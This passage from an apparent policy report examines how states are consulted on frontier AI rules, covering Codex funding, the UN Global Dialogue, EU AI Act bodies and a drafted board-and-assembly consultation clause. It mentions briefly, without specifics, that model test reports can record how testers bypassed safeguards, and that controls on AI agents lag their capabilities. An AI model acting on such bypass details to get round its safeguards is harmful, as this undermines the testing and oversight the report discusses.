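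There are a few signs of influence over what Codex works on. In 2008 Ghana, which the fund supported, started a revision of the guidelines on supplementary foods for older infants. Paraguay started work on a sweetener, stevioside. But British aid had paid for Ghana to attend six Codex meetings in 2002, before the fund existed, so Ghana might have started the revision without the fund's help. Neither case shows that paying for travel changed the text of a standard.

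Later studies still found uneven participation. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* covers Codex's review of its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for older babies. Between 2009 and 2019, 134 of 189 members attended at least some sessions, but only 28 per cent of those 134 stayed involved throughout. Richer countries took part more than poorer ones. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* reports that high-income countries made up 47.9 per cent of country representation in talks on nutrition labels between 2016 and 2023, although they are well under half of Codex's members.

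### Staff at home, and who pays for them

A delegate whose travel is funded may still have nothing useful to contribute. The FAO report describes national Codex offices without enough staff, experts who soon leave for other jobs, and governments that send someone different to each meeting. Many countries also lack the laboratories to produce data on their own foods. The University of Reading's *Food Law News* (2010) reported that by 2010 Codex delegates generally supported shifting the fund's effort from funding attendance to building national capacity.

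A second fund began doing that in 2016. *Codex Trust Fund*, a Codex Alimentarius web page, says the fund's 43 projects, involving 62 countries, led to more proposals, national positions and data from poorer members. This is the organisation's account of its own programme, with no comparison to countries that got no help.

The second fund was supposed to run until 2027 on $3.3 million a year from donors. By September 2025 it had paused several projects and could not start new ones, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). Two months later, Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission* confirmed that the fund was being phased out. The shortage also affected the expert committee that assesses food additives and contaminants for all Codex members. The committee postponed its evaluation of dioxins and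 limited its October 2025 meeting to arsenic.

Voluntary funding is a weak basis for a right to be heard, since donors can withdraw it at any time. Compulsory contributions from all members would be steadier, but capability holders would probably pay the largest share and might not want to finance their critics.

Who pays for delegates' travel also matters. Nestlé, which sells infant formula and many other foods subject to Codex standards, paid for delegates from Mali to attend Codex sessions in 2008. At the IPPC, more than 45 countries received help with travel in 2009, but the convention's own trust fund paid for only five or six of them. The European Commission, which also negotiates at the IPPC, runs a separate travel fund of €250,000 a year. Such funding can make a delegate cautious even if the donor gives no instructions. An AI body should refuse travel money from developers, or at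 least pool it and let someone other than the developers choose who receives it.

Conditions on funding can limit waste. The Codex fund required applicants to rank the meetings they wanted to attend and explain how they would prepare. Each delegate had to report back within a month, and a country that sent no report could not get money the following year. These rules encouraged governments to prepare but also favoured those that already had a working office to fill in the forms.

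#### Sharing experts and positions

Small states can save effort by agreeing on a common position. EU members meet before every Codex session to agree on their views, which one speaker then presents. The FAO report says that this strengthens the EU in negotiations, but that most poorer regions could not afford so many preparatory meetings. Latin American countries use a cheaper method, in which one country speaks and several others support it. The report calls this very effective but does not measure its effect. Africa's regional Codex website went largely unused, and countries did not keep its database of experts up to date.

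A pooled position can hide a disagreement or an unusual local problem, so IPPC regions let a country keep its own position when it disagrees with its neighbours. An AI assembly could do the same and attach any separate statements to the regional text.

A shared technical secretariat would go further. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) recommends a "light" secretariat to handle coordination and documents for the UN's dialogue, leaving scientific questions to the UN's expert panel. A light secretariat would keep meetings organised, but it would not give small states anyone to read drafts for them.

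A secretariat that worked for the assembly could employ a dozen specialists to analyse each proposal once for everyone, and they would still be there after a delegate had moved to another job. But the staff's opinion could become the assembly's by default, because few members could challenge it. The staff should therefore set out several options, with the likely effect of each on different kinds of country, and leave the choice to the states.

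### How few states can examine a frontier model

Camelli and de Mooij write that many states have no infrastructure for testing AI safety. They also cite 2025 figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that more than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI. In the same figures, American and Chinese companies run over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations worldwide use for AI work.

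These figures cover only computers, so they are a rough guide to a state's ability to evaluate models. A state can rent computing power abroad, and a country with a large data centre may have nobody who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities. States are probably limited more by a lack of skilled people and access to models than by a lack of computing power. Developers decide who may examine an unreleased model, and they compete with governments to hire the people who could do it.

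A small ministry also could not follow all the work under way. Camelli and de Mooij count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. They suggest online consultations, written submissions and regional workshops, which cost less than flying people to Geneva. But the UN gave its dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so even these depend on donors or existing staff. The Codex complaint about ignored comments also suggests that remote participants need a right to speak in the drafting groups, not just a link to the plenary.

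AI models could help a small delegation read long technical papers. That would raise the second number in the formula at the start of this section, but the delegation might be relying on a developer's product to judge that developer's claims.

### When the evidence is secret

Food regulators can publish most of what they know about arsenic, but the evidence on a frontier model is harder to share. A full test report may show competitors how a company built the model. It may also describe how testers got past the safeguards, or what dangerous help the model then gave, and publishing those details could cause the harm the tests were meant to prevent.

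There are three main ways to consult states without giving them everything.

| Arrangement | What the consulted states get | What they do not get |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The subjects of the tests and the main results | The test questions, the details of failures, and the means to check the summary |
| Cleared experts | The judgement of a few people who have read the full file | The evidence behind that judgement |
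| Independent scientific panel | One assessment, the same for every state | The raw results, and anything that developers kept from the panel |

A *summary* is quick and reaches every state, but its author can make a result look better than it was. Suppose a model gave testers seriously dangerous help in 6 of 200 attempts, and the developer summarised this as "low risk". Readers could not tell whether the testers were experts or beginners, or whether the safeguards were on.

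The body's rules could reduce this problem by listing facts that every summary must include: which dangers the tests covered, who ran them, how long they had, whether they tested the version due for release, and whether any result crossed the developer's own safety limit. These facts would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor.

*Cleared experts* promise to keep the file secret, so they can read all of it and check whether a summary is fair. But an expert who tells a government "the evidence does not support a 30-day notice period" may be unable to say why, and the government then has to trust the expert or ignore the advice. The assembly would also struggle to write recommendations detailed enough to oblige a board to answer in detail. Countries without specialists would have nobody to nominate, so countries in the same region would need to share experts. If developers or their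 home governments can refuse clearance, they can keep out the people most likely to find fault.

With an *independent scientific panel*, each state doesn't have to find its own expert, and the panel's view carries more weight than one government's. But Camelli and de Mooij point out that access to information about models depends on the developers' cooperation. A panel with no right to demand files sees only what companies choose to show it, and the consulted states may never learn what is missing. A panel that must agree on a single text may also leave out a minority's warning. An annual assessment is also of little help with a decision due next month.

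For a pending decision, it is probably best to require a summary with compulsory contents and have a small group of cleared experts compare it with the full file and say publicly if it is misleading. The panel is better suited to slower questions, such as which tests are worth running. Even with all of these, the consulted states would still depend on other people's reading of the evidence, and a board could still try to hide a bad result by claiming it is too dangerous to share. The independent reviewer who redacts the board's answers should therefore also decide which evidence stays secret.

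Much useful advice does not require access to the secret file. Like the residents of Denver, a state with no AI laboratory can offer local knowledge, such as which languages its emergency services use or which of its hospitals already rely on a model that the board is about to restrict. It can do so only if the board asks early enough and someone at home has time to collect the evidence.

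## Judging the consultation offered by today's AI bodies

A state that has collected its evidence still needs a body to send it to. In late 2026 it could speak at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every government. It could also try to take its evidence to the European Commission, which regulates the most capable models on the EU market, or to one of the smaller groups of states that cooperate on AI and choose their own members.

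| Body | Who gets a hearing | Executive addressed | Must it answer? | By when | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All states, companies, civil society | None | No | No deadline | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | No | No deadline | Nothing |
| EU advisory forum | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia | European Commission and a board of member states | No | No deadline | Nothing |
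| EU scientific panel: warning about a model | 60 experts | The Commission's AI Office | It must act or close the warning, but need not give reasons | Two weeks | No stated consequence |
| EU scientific panel: request for a company's documents | 60 experts | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, with reasons for a refusal | Two weeks | No stated consequence |
| Drafting of the EU code of practice | About 1,000 participants | Thirteen drafters, then the Commission | Not point by point | No deadline | Nothing |
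| G7 Hiroshima process | Members, and guests the host invites | G7 governments | No | No deadline | Nothing |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member institutes | The same institutes | No | No deadline | Nothing |

Only the EU's scientific panel addresses an executive that has to decide something by a deadline, and its members are experts, not states.

### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

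The UN General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which limits them to non-military uses of AI. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Assembly described the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, and gave it no decisions to make.

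The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they present it at the Dialogue. The panel's co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its members' views.

The panel published its first report in July 2026, without any policy recommendations. The co-chairs thought that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Leaving them out may protect the panel, but it gives governments no advice to accept or refuse. The report warned, for example, that the software tasks AI agents can handle are growing rapidly in size, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag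 behind. A government can agree with that warning and still do nothing.

Developing countries asked for a limited role in guiding the administration of the UN's AI panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, member governments of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, help to choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. This probably makes the IPCC's reports harder to ignore, because a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dispute the findings later. But an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, which is far too long for a report on frontier AI.

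Resolution 79/325 only "encourages" UN agencies to consider the two bodies' contributions, within their existing mandates and resources. The encouragement covers only their work on building countries' AI capacity, so an agency could ignore everything the Dialogue had discussed about safety without going against it. This is weaker than even the weak clause in the earlier invented example, under which the board "shall" consider the assembly's views.

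### The Geneva session and what follows it

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an international law blog post, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The higher figure comes from a UN web page and may include people who registered but did not attend. The lower figure is probably safer to use because it accompanies the co-chairs' own account.

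Sources also disagree about whether the United States took part. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as absent, but Tanner and colleagues name the White House adviser who spoke there, Katie Strickland. The US government seems to have taken part at a low level. That is a serious limitation, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, by the scientific panel's count.

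The organisers consulted more widely before the meeting than at it. Over six months they collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta report that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

It is much harder to find out what became of the submissions. The United Nations transcript of one session shows that organisers wanted the discussions to produce ideas "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary". The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released that summary on 8 September, and it runs to 18 pages. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office, lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

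- AI holds great promise for development but also brings risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

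Almost any government could sign these statements, and none of them gives a particular organisation a task and a deadline. Wording that has to suit everyone tends to be vague, as with consensus advice at ICANN. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

The Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition of companies and campaigners, reports a similar complaint from its discussion groups at a side event in Geneva. They thought multilateral forums had failed to show how participants' input affects the results. The participants were self-selected, but their point is easy to check. Anyone who sent one of the 1,500 submissions can search the summary for their own, and will find no explanation if it is missing.

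The next round has a more definite task. In October 2026 the General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Resolution 79/325 also requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both bodies. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) places that review in September 2027 and predicts that the consultations will shape what the Dialogue becomes.

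The Assembly may also decide at the review whether the two bodies continue. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, while the panel has a three-year term. The review is therefore the decision to influence for states that want the Dialogue to do more, and all of them have a vote in it.

### Influence without an executive

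The Dialogue has no executive whose decisions it could change, so it cannot have influence as defined at the start. Aneja and Gupta similarly argue that the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments or to hold powerful actors to account. Researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms under discussion, so another forum for describing them adds little.

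The usual reply is that a forum can shape norms, meaning shared expectations about how governments and companies should behave, even if it decides nothing. The EJIL: Talk! post describes the Dialogue as a place where states can compare and contest their different ways of regulating AI, and sometimes make them compatible. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds that the UN can bring all countries together on formally equal terms, which the G7 and the OECD cannot, but concedes that this universality makes agreement on substance harder. Aneja and Gupta accept part of this reply, since they want the Dialogue to use its norm-setting role to build clearer expectations of AI companies, such as compulsory disclosures.

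Governments' statements in Geneva suggest where norms might form. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law. EJIL: Talk! considers agreement much more likely on wider access to AI technology.

It is also hard to credit a norm to one forum. Protecting children was among the strongest themes in Geneva, but G7 leaders had called for age-appropriate AI systems in June, three weeks earlier. If many countries adopt such rules in 2027, the Dialogue may have helped, or the countries may all have been responding to the same public concern. A better test would be whether governments have changed their positions by the September 2027 review on a subject they disagreed about in July 2026, such as the place of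 human rights. Many of the Geneva statements are online, so researchers could make the comparison.

The reply is right that a forum without an executive can matter over several years, but such a forum does not help a state that objects to a decision a regulator will take next month.

### The EU's regulator and its advisers

The European Commission does take such decisions. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

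Since 2024, the EU has amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed by 16 months the duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those employers use to select staff. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

#### The advisory forum

The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large companies, according to *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). Five public and standards bodies, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, have permanent seats. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report on its activities.

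Under Article 67 of the Act, the forum may prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article gives it no express right to advise unasked, so it may never get to comment formally on the decision that worries its members most. The Commission also has no duty to answer an opinion it requested.

Technical standards are an exception. The Commission must consult the forum when it asks Europe's standards organisations to write a standard for the Act, and when it drafts *common specifications*, which can be used when no suitable standard exists. If the Commission skipped this step, someone could ask a court to annul the result, as happened in the isoglucose case. But a court has less reason to protect a stakeholder forum's role than an elected parliament's.

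The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025. In April 2026, civil-society groups complained about the delay and said they had asked the AI Office several times for a timetable without getting enough information (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, 2026). The Commission appointed the members on 1 June. The forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November, more than three months after the Commission gained its new powers.

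#### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel has more power. Its 60 experts, none of whom may work for an AI provider, can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*. This is a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with *systemic risk*, a classification that brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

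1. Members of the panel may prepare an alert on their own initiative.
2. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60, must approve it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
4. The Office either launches a measure, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model, or closes the alert.
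5. If the Office decides to act, it first informs the board of member states, and three of the panel's experts advise on the measure.

The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, which is a warning about a dangerous model backed by a majority of the panel. This is odd, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses to request a company's documents for the panel or refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help. It must also report regularly to the member states' board on the panel's document requests, but the procedure for alerts requires it to inform the board only when it acts.

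An alert also does not oblige the European Commission to investigate. *Article 90* of the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one.

Closing an alert could still damage the Office's reputation. If the model later caused serious harm, the Office would have closed a written warning from most of the EU's own experts, and officials would know this when they decided. That raises the reputational part of R if outsiders eventually learn of the alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either.

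The panel depends heavily on the body it advises. The Commission appoints the panel's chair, on its recommendation, and chooses which experts work on each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre supply the secretariat, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. This arrangement makes it easier to share confidential files, but an official could use it to slow down a critic. The panel's right to prepare alerts without being asked is therefore a valuable safeguard.

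The panel can request documents from a company with the support of only a third of its members, or 20 people. Even if the Office agrees, only the expert leading the task and the designated contributors may see the documents. The other members would have to rely partly on trust when voting on an alert, and secrecy creates the same difficulty for states.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts for the twelve months from August 2025, before it gained full powers of investigation. But the Commission didn't appoint the experts until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those months. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

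Up to 12 experts, a fifth of the panel, may come from outside the EU and its close partners such as Norway. They serve as individuals and are not allowed to represent their governments. Neither advisory body gives foreign governments the right to a hearing, even though a company that changes a model to satisfy the Commission may well release the same version worldwide.

### Who got to shape the code of practice

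The EU's widest consultation on frontier AI was on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code in four working groups, starting in September 2024. About 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts at plenary sessions and workshops.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that some participants had much better access than others. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarises their report. The companies that build the models, including 15 from the United States, attended dedicated workshops with the working-group chairs. Civil-society groups, publishers and smaller firms mostly had to express their views in workshops by using emojis to vote for questions and comments on an online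 platform. The Commission's spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels.

That answer, at least as Kroet quotes it, does not address the dedicated workshops. Article 56 of the Act also treats the groups differently. The AI Office may invite providers of general-purpose models to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". There is a reasonable case for meeting separately with the companies that must carry out the rules, since they know best what a test costs or how long it takes, but the other participants cannot dispute a claim about costs if they never hear it.

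The complaints continued as the deadline approached. In June 2025 the same two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It was about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claimed that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

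Better access doesn't prove influence. The campaigners concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that companies had weakened the rules on advanced AI. A stronger test would compare successive drafts to see whether the changes match what companies asked for in the workshops held in between. Even if they did, the drafters might have been responding to someone else. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, so at least one state outside the EU gave its views without any formal right to be consulted. The Commission would have less reason to worry about a similar letter from a state with no large AI companies.

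A later dispute concerned who is responsible for the code's text. The AI Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, including during development, but the code appears to exempt them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to correct this. The Commission replied that it could only assess whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns and explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts.

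If the Commission is right that it can only approve or reject the whole code, nobody has to answer a specific objection to the finished text, because the thirteen drafters have completed their work. An executive that wanted to avoid awkward questions could deliberately separate drafting from approval in this way, though there is no evidence that the Commission did so for that reason.

Companies that sign the code can continue to discuss it in a Signatory Taskforce. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page carries a notice of the taskforce's fourth meeting, which dealt with the chapters on safety and copyright. The advisory forum, which represents a much wider range of interests, had met twice by the end of November 2026.

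### What non-members can do in the AI clubs

Governments outside the EU, the G7 and similar groups have even fewer ways to be heard there. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs a framework through which companies can publish reports on how they apply the code. Other governments can read these reports and join a Friends Group of countries that support the process. But supporting the code does not entitle a government to an answer if it asks for changes.

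The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process. A non-member that had prepared a proposal on the code would have found the leaders discussing other subjects.

The summit itself gave invited participants better access. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions. It also invited executives from six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and several start-ups. The leaders discussed regulation with technology executives over a working lunch. Most governments had no such opportunity. The host chooses the guests each year, so a country that presses an unwelcome point cannot be sure of being invited back to follow it up.

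The network of national AI safety and security institutes is a more technical group. Governments founded it in November 2024 with ten members, including only one from Africa, Kenya. Its members compare methods for testing models and carry out joint tests. Their founding statement promised to share information and tools with countries at all levels of development, which could be very useful to a ministry with no testers of its own. But receiving results does not give a country a say in what the network tests. For example, a state might know that a model's safeguards fail in its main language, which none of the institutes uses, but it has no formal way to put the problem on the network's agenda.

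Some states may prefer an organisation that admits them as full members. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Membership would give them a formal place, but their influence would depend on how the organisation makes decisions.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither promise obliges the signatories to consult anyone else. Other countries could benefit from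 the alerts if the signatories pass them on, but they would learn of an incident only after it had happened. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call gives its signatories no influence over several of the main capability holders.

Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Consultation with states outside the G20 is not among them, but governments have yet to negotiate the terms. The European Union and the African Union both belong to the G20, so most European and African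 countries would be represented at least indirectly. Small states in the Caribbean and the Pacific would depend on an invitation from Britain, including Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose ambassador will co-chair the UN Dialogue in 2027.

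## Drafting a consultation clause for a frontier AI body

No current AI body requires an executive to answer all states by a deadline, so a drafter has to build such a clause from rules that other organisations have tried. The body, clauses and scores in the following case are invented, but the model releases and government measures used for comparison are real.

A board of 15 capability-holding states sets rules for frontier AI, and an assembly of all 193 UN member states advises it. The board can adopt a rule with eight votes. Far fewer than 15 states can build a frontier model today, so some of the 15 have developers well behind the leaders.

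The board's draft testing requirement would make developers give approved testers access to each new frontier model for 30 days before release. The testers would have to check the model's safeguards in six languages. Several states without frontier AI have evidence that safeguards that work in English fail in their own main languages, so they want the tests to cover ten more languages.

### The ordinary procedure

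> 1. On day 0 the Board shall publish its draft in all the Assembly's working languages, with the options it considered and the evidence for each.
> 2. By day 45 the Assembly may adopt recommendations by two thirds of the members voting. If it adopts none, the Board may adopt the measure.
> 3. By day 75 the Board shall publish a reply that accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives reasons for each rejection. It may not adopt the measure before it replies.
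> 4. The Board may reject a recommendation only if nine of its fifteen members vote to do so, however many attend.
> 5. If the Board rejects a recommendation, the measure may not take effect for 10 days. During those 10 days the Assembly may suspend it once, until a date no more than 60 days after the reply. During a suspension the two bodies shall seek an agreed text. If they do not agree on one, the Board's text takes effect when the suspension ends.
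> 6. If the Board has not replied by day 75, the measure may not take effect. The President of the Assembly shall convene a debate within 10 working days, and the Board shall hold a recorded vote on the recommendations by day 105. A rejection then has the same consequences as a rejection on day 75.
> 7. If the Board makes a substantial change that the Assembly neither requested nor agreed to, the procedure starts again.

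Under the two-thirds rule in paragraph 2, one government's objection cannot weaken the advice, as it can at ICANN. The 15 board members also sit in the assembly, but if every state votes, they need 50 allies to block a recommendation. The deadline in the same paragraph stops the assembly from holding up a rule by never giving an opinion.

Paragraph 4 specifies nine members because absences can make a percentage threshold ineffective, as at ICANN. With 13 members present, 60 per cent would be eight votes, no more than the board needs to adopt a rule.

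| Day | Board accepts | Board rejects | Board ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Board publishes its draft | Board publishes its draft | Board publishes its draft |
| 45 | Assembly recommends ten more languages | Assembly recommends ten more languages | Assembly recommends ten more languages |
| 75 | Board replies and adopts the amended rule | Board replies with reasons, after at least nine votes | No reply, so the rule cannot take effect |
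| 85 | Rule in force | Last day for the assembly to suspend the rule | Rule still blocked |
| 89 | Rule in force | Talks, if the assembly has suspended the rule | Last day for the debate |
| 105 | Rule in force | Talks continue | Last day for the recorded vote |
| 135 | Rule in force | Board's text in force at the latest | Rule in force, or suspended until day 165 at the latest |

#### The board accepts

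The board replies on day 75, names an official who will find testers for the ten languages, and adopts the amended rule the same day. Anyone can compare it with the day 0 draft, which covered six languages. The change is good evidence of influence, but not proof, since the board may have left the languages out to have something to concede.

#### The board rejects

Suppose instead that ten members vote to reject the advice because qualified testers exist for only four of the ten languages. The board would lose 12 by adding all ten. If it refuses, it loses 4 from bad publicity, plus 5 for each month of suspension. A full two-month suspension would bring the loss to 14, so the board would accept the advice if it expected one. But it expects the assembly to give up after one month, for a loss of 9, so it refuses.

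If the assembly then suspends the rule for the full 60 days, the board loses 10 by waiting. It would lose only 5 by adding the four languages that already have testers, so it does better to offer them at once if the assembly will lift the suspension in return. By the second month, the board would lose less than 5 by waiting out the remaining delay, so it would do better to wait. The assembly should therefore decide before day 75 whether it would accept only four languages.

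#### The board ignores the advice

If the board doesn't reply, it cannot bring its own rule into force, and it must vote in public on the ten languages by day 105. Eight votes in favour would add them to the rule. Nine votes against would count as a rejection, so the board would have to give reasons and the rule could be suspended until day 165. A board that wants its rule in force soon therefore does better to refuse openly on day 75.

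#### When the ninth vote matters

The threshold changes the result when exactly eight members want to reject the advice. They are a majority but cannot adopt their own text over the advice, and the other seven cannot adopt the assembly's version. If each member independently had a 50 per cent chance of voting to reject, this split would occur in about 20 per cent of votes. With a 70 per cent chance, it would occur in about 8 per cent, and with an 80 per cent chance, in about 1 per cent. States tend to vote in blocs, so these figures are only a rough guide.

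A deadlock helps the assembly only if the eight want a testing rule. If they are equally content without one, they can let the deadlock continue.

The first 75 days pass whatever the board decides, so they don't add to R, what the board loses by refusing. Only the suspension makes refusing much slower than accepting. Founders who want a faster procedure could shorten the board's 30 days for replying without weakening the assembly's bargaining position. A shorter suspension would reduce what the board might concede, and allowing less than 45 days for advice would leave many states no time to collect evidence.

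### Acting first in an emergency

Some dangers cannot wait 75 days. Testers might discover that a model already on sale gives effective help with attacks on power grids, for example. An urgent clause could read:

> 1. The Board may adopt an urgent measure without prior advice if ten members find that serious harm is likely within 75 days. The measure shall name the models it covers.
> 2. Within 72 hours the Board shall report to the Assembly what it has done, what harm it expects and why it could not wait.
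> 3. The President of the Assembly shall convene a debate within 10 working days, even if the Board has withdrawn the measure by then.
> 4. The measure lapses after 90 days unless the Board confirms it, with published reasons, by completing the ordinary procedure. The day of adoption counts as day 0 of that procedure.
> 5. The Board may not repeat a lapsed measure on the same facts.

In June 2026 the United States took a comparable measure on its own. According to the German broadcaster DW, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

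Under the urgent clause, a board that had taken the same step would have reported to the assembly by 15 June and faced a debate by 26 June, four days before the controls ended. Because the controls ended before the measure would have lapsed on 10 September, the board would never have had to confirm it. A board could take a series of such short measures without completing the ordinary procedure for any of them. Paragraph 3 therefore requires a debate even after the board has withdrawn the measure.

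#### How the urgent route could replace the ordinary one

A board that loses 5 units for each month without its rule avoids losing about 12 by calling the rule urgent and skipping the 75-day wait. It also gains from acting first, because by the time the assembly gives its advice, developers have already hired testers and set up procedures for six languages, so any change looks like a disruption. US agencies have used a similar exception heavily, and there is no obvious reason why an AI board would be more restrained.

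Several parts of the clause are there to limit this:

- *The vote.* If eight members could adopt an urgent measure, the urgent route would be an easy way round the nine votes needed to reject advice. Requiring ten removes that incentive, but it also lets six members block action in a real emergency.
- *The link to the ordinary procedure.* The board has to reply to the assembly by day 75, and the urgent measure lapses on day 90. Without this link, the board could confirm its own measure by publishing a page of reasons, and nobody would have had a chance to advise on it.
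- *The named models.* The board can restrict a particular dangerous model, but it cannot use an emergency to write a testing rule for all future ones.
- *The ban on repeats.* Without it, the board could adopt the same measure again on day 91.

The founders could also have an independent reviewer examine every urgent measure in any year when more than a quarter of the board's measures are urgent. This should lead to a review, not a ban on further urgent measures, because the share may be high for good reasons in a dangerous year.

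The timetable could leave the dangerous model unrestrained for 45 days. If the assembly suspends the permanent measure on day 75, the urgent measure still lapses on day 90, and a replacement for the permanent one may not take effect until day 135. Letting the urgent measure continue would close the gap, but then the board would lose nothing by waiting and would have no reason to compromise, as with the seabed mining rules that apply provisionally.

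The least bad option is probably to keep the urgent measure in force during a suspension, but only for the models it names. This protects the public from the known danger. The board also cannot extend the restriction to newer models until the suspension ends, which gives it a reason not to wait. If the board cares only about the named models, the assembly has little to bargain with, but that seems right when the danger is serious.

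### How the periods compare with the pace of AI

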